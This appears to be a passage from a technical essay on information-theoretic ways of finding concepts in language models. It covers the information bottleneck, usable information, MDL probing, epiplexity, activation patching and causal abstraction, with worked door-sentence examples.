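The second row groups the histories by predictive state. Merging HT with TH saves 0.32 bits and loses no information about the next toss, because both histories leave the two coins equally likely. Wang and Dai prove that, in general, the predictive state keeps all the information in the data about the chosen future, and that any other summary that does so must contain enough to recover the predictive state. They also prove, for sources with finitely many symbols and independent draws, that encoding distinctions within a predictive state wastes bits even when the receiver tolerates some error.

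The groupings in the third and fourth rows store almost the same number of bits, but the fourth is useless for prediction because whether the two tosses matched gives no information about which coin produced them. The number of bits a grouping stores is therefore a poor guide to its value unless we also count the bits it supplies about something else.

The result also depends on how much of the future has to be predicted. Wang and Dai give the example of a source that emits two random bits and then repeats the first. Someone who has seen the first bit and wants to predict only the second can forget the first, but then they can't predict the third. In general, only a state defined by the entire future can be updated without losing information needed later.

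For the door sentences, the entropy of the predictive states is 2 bits if only the language and the state of the door affect what comes next. If we only need to predict the correct answer, in a fixed form, to "Can someone walk through?", the entropy is 1 bit. With a real language model, nearly every text is its own predictive state, so the entropy of the states is close to the entropy of the texts. To get a more useful figure, we have to merge texts whose predictions are similar but not identical, which loses some predictive information.

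### Trading bits for accuracy

Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with such losses. The rate is the number of bits a summary keeps about the original, and the distortion is a measure of the resulting error. The best summaries are those with the lowest distortion for a given rate. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000, is a version that replaces the error with information about some variable of interest. It looks for the summary *Z* of *X* that minimises

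I(*X*; *Z*) − β I(*Z*; *Y*)

where *Y* is the variable of interest and β is the number of stored bits that one relevant bit is worth. In the coin table, *Y* is the next toss. Going from two groups (HH or anything else) to three costs 0.66 more bits and gains less than 0.04 bits about the next toss. Of the five groupings, the one with three groups is therefore best only if β is above about 18. Between about 8.5 and 18, two groups are best, and below that it is best to store nothing.

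This gives a possible answer to how fine a set of concepts should be, a question that no definition based on exact sameness could settle. The answer still depends on *Y* and β, which someone has to choose.

Human languages seem to make a similar trade-off. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) found that colour vocabularies across languages are close to the best possible for their complexity. A single parameter like β accounted for much of the difference between languages, some of which use fewer, broader terms than others. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) reports a similar result for container names in Dutch and French.

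### Comparing human categories with a model's

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about people in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They argue that human categories are "inefficient" but richer in meaning, while language models compress concepts aggressively. Their data come from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

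They took vectors for these items from more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Some vectors came from the models' input tables and others from hidden layers, using the prompt "This is a" followed by the item. They sorted the vectors with k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster.

Shani and colleagues compared the clusters with the human categories using mutual information, rescaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input tables, but the highest score in their detailed results is 0.29, and most are below 0.10. The evidence for broad agreement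 therefore comes mainly from the hidden layers.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, then compared the ranking with people's ratings. With vectors from the input tables, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.38 for BERT-large and below 0.2 for most models that predict the next token. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. These low scores show that typicality is hard to read from the cosine between two vectors, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack the information, because training doesn't single out one way of measuring angles, as Park, Choe and Veitch pointed out.

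The claim about efficiency rests on a score that adds the two sides of the trade-off:

*L* = I(*X*; *C*) + β · (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

A lower score counts as more efficient. With β set to 1, the k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

This comparison strongly favours the clusters because k-means minimises the squared distances that make up the second term, and those distances are all measured in the model's own space. Suppose a model placed four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 4 and the trout at 5. People would group the three birds together, while k-means would pair the penguin with the trout.

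| Grouping | Bits | Squared distance | *L* | *L* if all distances were a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 | 0.83 |

The human grouping gets the worse score because the model put the penguin in the wrong place, so it would be odd to conclude that people's concept of a bird is inefficient. The last column shows a second problem. *L* adds bits to squared distances, so shrinking every distance by the same factor reverses the result even though the arrangement is unchanged.

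Research on colour avoids the first problem, because it judges a vocabulary by how well it conveys the colours people perceive. By that standard, human colour categories are close to optimal. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, applied the same standard to language models. The models varied widely when asked to name colours in English, and larger models trained to follow instructions named them more like English speakers and more efficiently.

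They also gave models random systems of made-up colour words and simulated passing them down through generations of learners, with the models learning from examples in the prompt. The systems became more efficient over the generations, as they do in experiments with people. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of near-optimal systems found among humans. The other models settled on simple systems with little detail. These results support Shani and colleagues' claim that some models compress more than people do, but contradict their claim that people are inefficient.

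### Compression across a whole model

Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between *L* and performance on a general knowledge test across 13 models (r = −0.20). *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) found a link between compression and performance using a different measure. The researchers estimated how much information a model's activations contain about the input text and about the text that follows, then divided the second estimate by the first. A high ratio means the model has discarded details that don't help it predict. Across six families of open models, this ratio correlated significantly with scores on six benchmarks.

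They also followed one model, OLMo2 7B, through training. The model first gained information about the following text, then gradually discarded information about the input. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had trouble with the second phase.

Estimating these quantities is difficult because activations are continuous. If different texts always produce different activations, an activation measured with perfect precision identifies its text and so contains all the information in it. Any smaller figure depends on how coarsely one measures the activation. Conklin and colleagues compare its direction with a set of random reference directions and record roughly which are closest. They also rescale the entropies to between 0 and 1, so the figures are not bits in the usual sense. Most of their results concern single tokens, and sequences of more than three tokens recur too rarely for reliable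 estimates. The ratio therefore measures how well a model keeps useful information about particular tokens or short sequences. A model could score well on it even if its activations did not group "The door is open." with "The door is not shut."

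## What can a reader with limited computing power extract?

An exact activation may identify the text that produced it, which is why Conklin and colleagues had to measure activations coarsely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact activations normally do identify the text in models that predict the next token. For any two different texts, some setting of the model's parameters gives them different last-token activations. Because activations depend smoothly on the parameters, the settings that give both texts the same activation form a vanishingly thin set. Random starting values have zero probability of landing in that set, and training doesn't move the model into it.

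The proof assumes exact real numbers, while actual models round. But when Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, they found no two alike in any model they tested. They also recovered 20-token texts from GPT-2 Small without error. Their method tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation, then does the same for the second token, and so on, so it needs the activations at every position. With only the last activation, the answer is still unique, but nobody has an efficient way to find it, a difficulty that *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes as computational.

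### Why mutual information can't tell one layer from another

The data-processing inequality is a theorem of Shannon's theory. For any function *f* and any concept *C*,

I(*f*(*X*); *C*) ≤ I(*X*; *C*)

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about *C* than the text does. If the text can also be recovered from the activations, they contain the same amount. The activation at the full stop of a door sentence therefore carries exactly 1 bit about whether the door is open. This is true at every layer, even in an untrained network with random weights, and it would still be true if we encrypted every activation with a reversible code.

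Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a probe is best understood as an estimate of mutual information. A probe's average error in bits can't fall below the true remaining uncertainty, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that they don't learn the task themselves, because on their view learning the task is the same as finding the information.

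They then showed that the quantity is uninformative about the model. Assuming that every activation is unique, BERT's activations contain the same information about grammar as the sentence itself, so we could use a perfect probe to learn about language but not about BERT. They saw one possible response, that BERT makes the information easier to extract, but they knew of hardly any attempt to define "easier" and urged others to work on it.

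Their experiments illustrate the need. They trained large probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, 0.13 bits more uncertainty remained with BERT than with fastText. A perfect reader could never do worse with BERT, because BERT's activations determine the word, which determines its fastText vector. Real probes have limited data and training, so their results already partly reflect how easy the information is to extract.

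Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem but rejected the premise that probing should estimate mutual information. If every sentence were given its own arbitrary serial number, the number would carry as much information about any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but it would be useless to anyone without the list matching numbers to sentences. A good measure has to distinguish the activations from the serial numbers.

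### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed such a measure. It starts from a family *V* of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor *f* turns an observation into probabilities for *C*. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average error of the best predictor in the family:

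H_V(*C* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(*C* | *X*)

Usable information is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(*X* → *C*) = H_V(*C*) − H_V(*C* | *X*)

H_V(*C*) is the error of the best predictor in the family *V* that doesn't see *X*. *V* must include predictors that ignore *X*, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

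In the door sentences, the two differ as much as they can. Let coordinate *a* be 1 if the adjective is "open" or "ouverte", and let *b* be 1 if the sentence is negative. If we ignore the language, the four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally likely.

| Sentence | *a* | *b* | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is open. | 1 | 0 | open |
| The door is not shut. | 0 | 1 | open |
| The door is shut. | 0 | 0 | shut |
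| The door is not open. | 1 | 1 | shut |

The door is open when exactly one of the coordinates *a* and *b* is 1 (their exclusive-or). A reader with unlimited computing power can apply this rule and get 1 bit of information about whether the door is open.

A linear reader computes a score *s* = w₁*a* + w₂*b* + *k* and converts it into a probability of "open", 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The scores of the two open sentences add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2*k*, and so do the scores of the two shut ones. Both groups therefore have the same average score whatever the weights, and raising the average for the open sentences raises it equally for the shut ones. Giving sentences different scores only raises the average error, because the error grows faster as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong. The reader does best by giving every sentence a score of 0, which means a probability of one half and an error of 1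 bit. The usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A reader who is allowed to use a cut-off does a little better. The rule "open if *a* + *b* is at least 1" is right for three of the four sentences. This reader gives "open" a probability of 2/3 when the sum is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, and extracts 0.31 bits. So two readers who both draw a straight line can extract different amounts of information.

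Now suppose an MLP in the next layer adds a third coordinate, *d*, equal to *a* + *b* − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. It is 1 only for "The door is not open." The linear score 20(*a* + *b* − 2*d*) − 10 is then 10 for both open sentences and −10 for both shut ones, and the reader gets more than 0.999 bits. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information by computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the layer only makes existing information easier to use.

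Usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. A reader who has only the public key can easily predict a message's encrypted form from the message, but the reverse is nearly impossible. Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to estimate with thousands of dimensions. For simple families such as linear predictors, the estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The R² scores in the experiments on belief states are closely related to usable information, because for a linear reader who predicts numbers with a fixed margin of error, usable information is R² times the variance of what is predicted.

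Hewitt and colleagues extended the measure to cover how much an activation adds to information the reader already has. They compared a probe given only a word's fixed vector with a probe given both the vector and the activation. In ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, information about parts of speech had appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second when measured by subtracting one probe's result from another's. It fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 when measured the new way. About half of the apparent loss was information that the word alone provides.

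### Who should the reader be?

The measure depends on the choice of *V*, which the theory does not specify. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, to be stated in advance. That seems reasonable, but it means that "the model has 0 bits about truth at this layer" is always a claim about both a model and a reader.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be, and that interventions raise the same problem. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm for a task the network can do. In experiments, Sutter and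 colleagues achieved a perfect match even with untrained language models, on a task that involved naming the person who receives something. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but misses whatever the network encodes nonlinearly.

### Counting the effort of reading

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) takes another approach, which counts the probe's complexity as well as its mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the part-of-speech labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send so that Bob can reconstruct all the labels.

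In the version called the online code, Alice sends a small first batch of labels uncompressed, and she and the receiver train the same probe on it. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. A label takes few bits to send when the probe predicts it correctly and confidently. Suppose there are a thousand labels, each "open" or "shut". If the linear reader has only *a* and *b*, every label takes about 1 bit, including the last. With *d* included, the first few labels take 1 bit each and the rest soon take almost none. The total therefore depends on how quickly the probe learns as well as on how good it finally becomes. The other version, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results.

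They tested this on ELMo with real part-of-speech labels and with a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
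| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but encoding the random labels took far more bits because the probe had to memorise them. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real ones. Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment on parts of speech, accuracy in the first contextual layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long.

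Alice and Bob still have to agree on a kind of probe, but the result seems to depend less on that choice. Usable information measures how well the best predictor in a family does, regardless of how hard that predictor is to find. If two layers both allow near-perfect prediction, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand, they have the same usable information but different code lengths.

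### The shortest program

Taking this idea to its limit, we can drop the agreement about probes and allow any program at all. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(*x*) = min {length of *p* : program *p* outputs *x* and stops}

A million repetitions of "ab" have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Unlike entropy, Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string and needs no probabilities. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

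No program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K exceeds a billion bits. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print. Trying every short program in turn doesn't help, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

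A language model nevertheless gives an upper bound. A standard coding method can store a text in about −log₂ p(*x*) bits, where p(*x*) is the probability the model gives it, and anyone with the same model can decode it. Therefore

K(*x*) ≤ −log₂ p(*x*) + (length of a program containing the model) + a small constant

If a model gives "The door is open." a probability of 2⁻³⁰, the first term is 30 bits. The second term is about 128 billion bits for Llama-3.1-8B, whose parameters take 16 bits each, so writing out a single sentence directly is much shorter. The bound becomes useful for very large collections of text, or if we assume that the decoder already has the model and count only the additional bits.

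Requiring a concept to have a short description excludes arbitrary groupings, but it isn't enough to pick out a concept such as truth. If a million sentences are labelled by coin toss, describing the labels takes about a million bits, whereas a rule has a fixed length however many sentences it covers. But rules such as "contains the word *la*" and "has fewer than six words" are much shorter than any rule for whether a sentence is true, so a search for the shortest description would find them long before it found truth.

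The result changes if the description can refer to a trained model, because a property that takes a long description to define from scratch may take a short one to define from the model's activations. This approach can also select the wrong property. Canavan and colleagues saw methods that favour labels a pretrained model can easily predict pick out political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy.

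### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, which have no pattern to learn. It also assumes unlimited computing time. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has a low complexity, since a short program and a short seed produce all of it, but no reader with a realistic amount of time can find any pattern in it. In January 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that deals with both problems. They define epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", by looking for the program *P* that minimises

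(length of *P*) + (average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*))

among all programs that can calculate probabilities for the data *X*, and generate samples like it, within a time limit *T*. The epiplexity is the length of the winning program. The average number of bits still needed to specify the data is the time-bounded entropy. The first is the structure a reader with that much time can learn, the second is what looks random to that reader.

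Suppose a 100-bit program leaves 900 bits of some data unexplained, and a slower 300-bit program leaves 500. If the time limit allows the slower program, it gives the smaller total, 800 bits instead of 1,000, so the data's epiplexity is 300 bits. If the limit rules it out, the same data has an epiplexity of 100 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 900. Coin tosses, pseudorandom numbers and simple repeating patterns have almost no epiplexity at any realistic time limit.

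Finzi and colleagues present the measure as a way to resolve three apparent paradoxes that arise from assuming a reader has unlimited time.

The first is that deterministic processing can't add information, yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from only the rules and its own games. In a small-scale study of this, language models were trained to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 applications of a fixed rule. Each of the three rules tested sets a cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, and all three are equally short to write down. Under rule 15, the outcome was easy to predict, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the outcome looked random, with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and recognisable moving shapes, with high epiplexity.

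The second is that the order in which one learns two things doesn't change the total information. In Shannon's theory, the bits in *X* plus the further bits in *Y* equal the bits in *Y* plus the further bits in *X*. But language models predict English better forwards than backwards. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the position followed by the moves. Putting the position first is harder, because the model has to work out how the position could have arisen, and with enough computing power this order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it were better at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

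The third is that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced it. In one experiment, the text began with a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow another, and continued with a sequence generated from the table. The researchers then deleted part of the table. The generating program only looked up probabilities, but the model also had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing and the model needed both methods. A detective novelist is in a similar position to the generating program, and can choose the murderer first without having to deduce who it was.

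More computing power doesn't always reveal more structure. When Finzi and colleagues had models predict rule 54 many steps ahead, epiplexity rose at first, because models with a larger computing budget learned more about the moving shapes. Beyond a certain budget, the models could apply the rule step by step, which takes a much shorter program, and epiplexity dropped abruptly.

### Estimating epiplexity

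Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. The simpler of their two methods records how many bits are needed to encode each batch of training data when the network first processes it, then subtracts the number the same batch would need at the end of training. If five batches need 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits at first, and each would need 3 at the end, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the training curve and its final level. Voita and Titov had used the same subtraction to estimate the size of a probe. The main difference is that they applied it to labels, while Finzi and colleagues apply it to the data themselves.

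The first method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. The second method trains a "student" network on samples generated by a "teacher" and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the student. It gives an actual code for the student, but takes two to ten times as long. The first method's estimates are usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that training a network to increase epiplexity directly would require a signal for each batch that takes little compute, which neither method provides.

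With the stricter method and equal computing budgets, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and chess games had more than small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity is why training on it helps with so many other tasks. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which a method for choosing training data had improved a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and found that the chosen data had higher epiplexity. These are correlations across a few datasets, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a given task.

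Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the researchers prove that for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity they estimate for natural data, and those estimates depend on how well they tuned the networks.

A more basic limit for the study of concepts is that epiplexity measures only how much a reader can extract, not what the reader extracts. If someone swapped "open" and "shut" throughout a training corpus, a program for the new corpus would need only one extra instruction. Its epiplexity would therefore be almost the same, although "The door is open" would now describe a shut door.

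### What each measure can say about a concept

Usable information and epiplexity both depend on a reader, but they limit that reader differently. Finzi and colleagues object that usable information restricts only the predictor, not the work of finding it, so the best predictor in a family may be one that nobody could train. Their measure, epiplexity, limits the time for both finding the predictor and running it. But of the two, only usable information can measure what a reader can learn about a particular concept.

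| Measure | Applies to | Can we compute it? | Depends on a reader? | Which concept, or how much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | A variable | Yes, if we know the probabilities | No | How much |
| Mutual information | Two variables | Yes, if we know the probabilities; hard to estimate from activations | No | How much about a concept someone has named |
| Usable information | Two variables, in a given direction | We can estimate it from samples for simple families | Yes, on the family of predictors | How much about a concept someone has named |
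| Description length of labels | A labelled dataset | Yes, for a given probe and code | Yes, on the probe and its training | How hard a named concept is to learn |
| Kolmogorov complexity | A single string | No, we can only find upper bounds | Only up to a constant | How much |
| Epiplexity | A source of data, usually a whole dataset | We can only estimate it | Yes, on the time limit | How much |

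A list of everything a limited reader can extract, made without naming concepts in advance, can include groupings that nobody would call concepts. We can give each of the eight door sentences the coordinates *a* and *b* and a third that is 1 for English. Of the 35 ways to split the sentences into two groups of four, a linear reader can then extract seven almost perfectly. Three of these are language, adjective and negation. The other four are majority rules and not concepts, such as whether a sentence has at least two of the properties of being English, being negative, and containing *open* or *ouverte*. Truth is not among the seven until some layer has computed it.

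## How can we tell whether a proposed concept is one the model uses?

A probe can read a property off a model's activations even if the model never uses that property. In the small network trained on the Mess3 source, for instance, the plane that reproduced the correct beliefs almost perfectly had hardly any effect on the predictions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions that a pattern of activations should meet before anyone claims that it represents a property:

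- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to do its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property.

A probe that works on new inputs is enough to establish the first condition. For the second, the researcher changes an activation so that it carries less information about the property, then checks whether the output gets worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers use the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the change to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. Harding leaves open which probes are plausible.

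The change must also leave other properties unchanged. In Harding's example, BERT fills the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". If someone removes the information about which nouns are plural and the two verbs become equally likely, BERT seems to have used that information. But if the removal also damaged information about the sentence's grammatical structure, that damage could explain the result just as well. Such side effects are common in practice. For example, erasing profession from BERT's activations also made gender harder to read from them.

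To test the third condition, the researcher finds a mistake the model makes and tries to correct it by changing the model's activation. Suppose a model is given "The door is not shut." and answers that nobody can walk through. If changing only the door's state in the activation, from shut to open, corrects the answer, the activation had misrepresented the door. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions close to the first two but omits the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

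### Do models agree about sentences that mean the same?

The least invasive tests only compare activations. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from BERT to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each of their five relations, one language model wrote 150 groups of sentences and another checked them. Each group has an anchor sentence and 50 others that share one property with it. Their measure, representational similarity analysis, works as follows:

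1. In each model, average the activations over each sentence's tokens at the second-to-last layer.
2. Compute the distance between every two of the 50 sentences (1 minus the correlation of their averages), which gives 1,225 distances.
3. Rank the distances and correlate one model's ranking with another's. A score of 1 means that the two models order the distances identically.

The table gives the average score over the groups and over pairs of models.

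| What the sentences in a group share | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| The task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| Scenario, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 0.33 |
| Nothing in particular (the anchors) | 0.48 |

The 50 sentences in a meaning group are all paraphrases, so the score of 0.50 in the second row means that paraphrases lying further apart in one model tend to lie further apart in others. It is not evidence that models treat paraphrases as the same. A model that treated them as fully equivalent would give them identical activations, so every distance would be zero and there would be nothing to correlate. To find out whether a model treats the group as a unit, one would have to compare distances within groups with distances between groups.

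In another experiment, which bears more directly on meaning, Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. Paraphrasing lowered agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22, so agreement depends on more than vocabulary. But turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president", which reverses who did what, made almost no difference. Changing negation lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18 across many pairs such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". These pairs differ in wording as well as logic, and the researchers acknowledge that such changes may alter several properties at once.

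Some agreement between models doesn't depend on meaning, since the score was still 0.31 when both models received the same lists of invented words with no sentence structure. Agreement is also much lower for details than for the overall layout. On ordinary web text, the score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 when restricted to the closest neighbours. Two models could therefore have similar overall layouts and still differ in whether "shut" lies closer to "nearly shut" or to "locked".

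### Asking the same question in different words

Comparing a model's answers is a more direct test of whether it treats two wordings alike. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) took this idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in different ways. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same answers to questions about either.

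The researchers record a model's answer to a question, then have the same model translate or paraphrase the question and answer the new version. They count how often the two answers agree. Because the model itself produces the new version, both versions should have the same meaning by its own standard. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the researchers' example, the model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and Marrakesch in German, but the capital is Rabat.

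Ohmer and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in five languages. Its answers often changed when a question was paraphrased or translated, even for questions about simple facts. They concluded from follow-up analyses that the model's grasp of a task depended on how the task was worded. Newer models have overtaken GPT-3.5, so the finding is mostly of historical interest, but the method works on any model that can paraphrase.

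A high consistency score is weak evidence on its own, because a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. Even answers that are both consistent and correct don't show how the model produces them. It could store the same capital separately for each language, as a bilingual encyclopedia does. Inconsistent answers don't rule out a shared concept either, since a model could represent both questions identically and go wrong only when it turns the result into German. Park and Choi's rule-then-exception experiment looked for inputs that change together during training, but it also left open how the model produces its answers because it did not intervene on the activations.

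### Moving an activation from one run to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B has one concept of a book or a separate one for each language. They used activation patching, the pasting of activations described earlier. In the source prompt, the model has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the target prompt, it has to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt begins with five worked examples, and the next token should start the translation.

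1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation at the last token after some layer.
2. Run it on the target prompt up to the same layer, and replace the activation at the last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and Chinese.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The results, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, changed twice with depth.

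| Layer of the replacement | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Replacing the activation in an early layer did not change the answer. Replacing it in the middle layers carried over the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept "book", so the model gave the Italian word for "lemon", which the later layers still took from the target prompt. If a single state had fixed both the word and its language, the answer would have changed directly from the Chinese word for "lemon" to the Italian word for "book".

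This still leaves two possibilities. The model may have one concept of a book, which it expresses in the required language, or it may have separate German and French concepts, each with a separate route to every output language. To distinguish between these, Dumas and colleagues took prompts about the same concept with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and averaged the activations at the word's last token. They then replaced the activations at the French word for "lemon" with this average, from a chosen layer onwards.

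If the concept is independent of language, each activation is roughly a shared part *c* plus a part *l* for its language, and the average is

*c* + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

If the languages share a concept, the shared part survives averaging, and the model should still produce the Chinese word for "book". If each language has its own concept, the average is a blend of five concepts that fits no language pair, and the probability of the right word should drop. The probability rose, while averaging over different prompts with the same two languages brought no such gain, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

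One of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so the Chinese word itself may have contributed. In a further experiment, the researchers inserted averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model defined the transplanted word. This avoids the problem for definitions in English and French, because the averages came only from other languages. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when the prompt contained the word itself, and sometimes closer.

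The averaging experiment also resembles the midpoint test of convexity described earlier, which suggests a weaker interpretation of the result. The five activations may still differ by language but lie close enough together that later layers handle their average in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use a language-neutral version of the concept, but not whether it normally forms one. It also covers only simple, mostly concrete words. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, and a sentence such as "La porte n'est pas fermée." would need more than a concept for each word.

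### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching a whole activation copies everything it contains. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy only the part that supposedly carries one variable, then compare the result with the prediction of an explicit algorithm. In the door example, the algorithm might first use the adjective and the negation to determine whether the door is open, then answer "yes" to "Can someone walk through?" if it is.

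Suppose the model has read "The door is not open" and we replace the part of its activation that supposedly carries the door's state with the same part from "The door is open". The algorithm's answer to "Is the door open?" changes from "no" to "yes". The model's answer should change too if that part carries the door's state, but not if it carries only the adjective "open", which is in both sentences. Repeating this over many pairs of sentences gives the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the model and the algorithm agree.

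The swapped part doesn't have to be a set of individual numbers. Researchers usually apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to both activations, swap a few of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to return to activation space. Distributed alignment search, one of the methods that Shafran and colleagues compared with regions, learns φ from examples. In its usual version, φ is a rotation, so the swapped part is a subspace.

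If the algorithm and the network agree on every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which is a simplified description that gives the right result for interventions as well as for ordinary inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this framework as a common language for research on how networks work internally.

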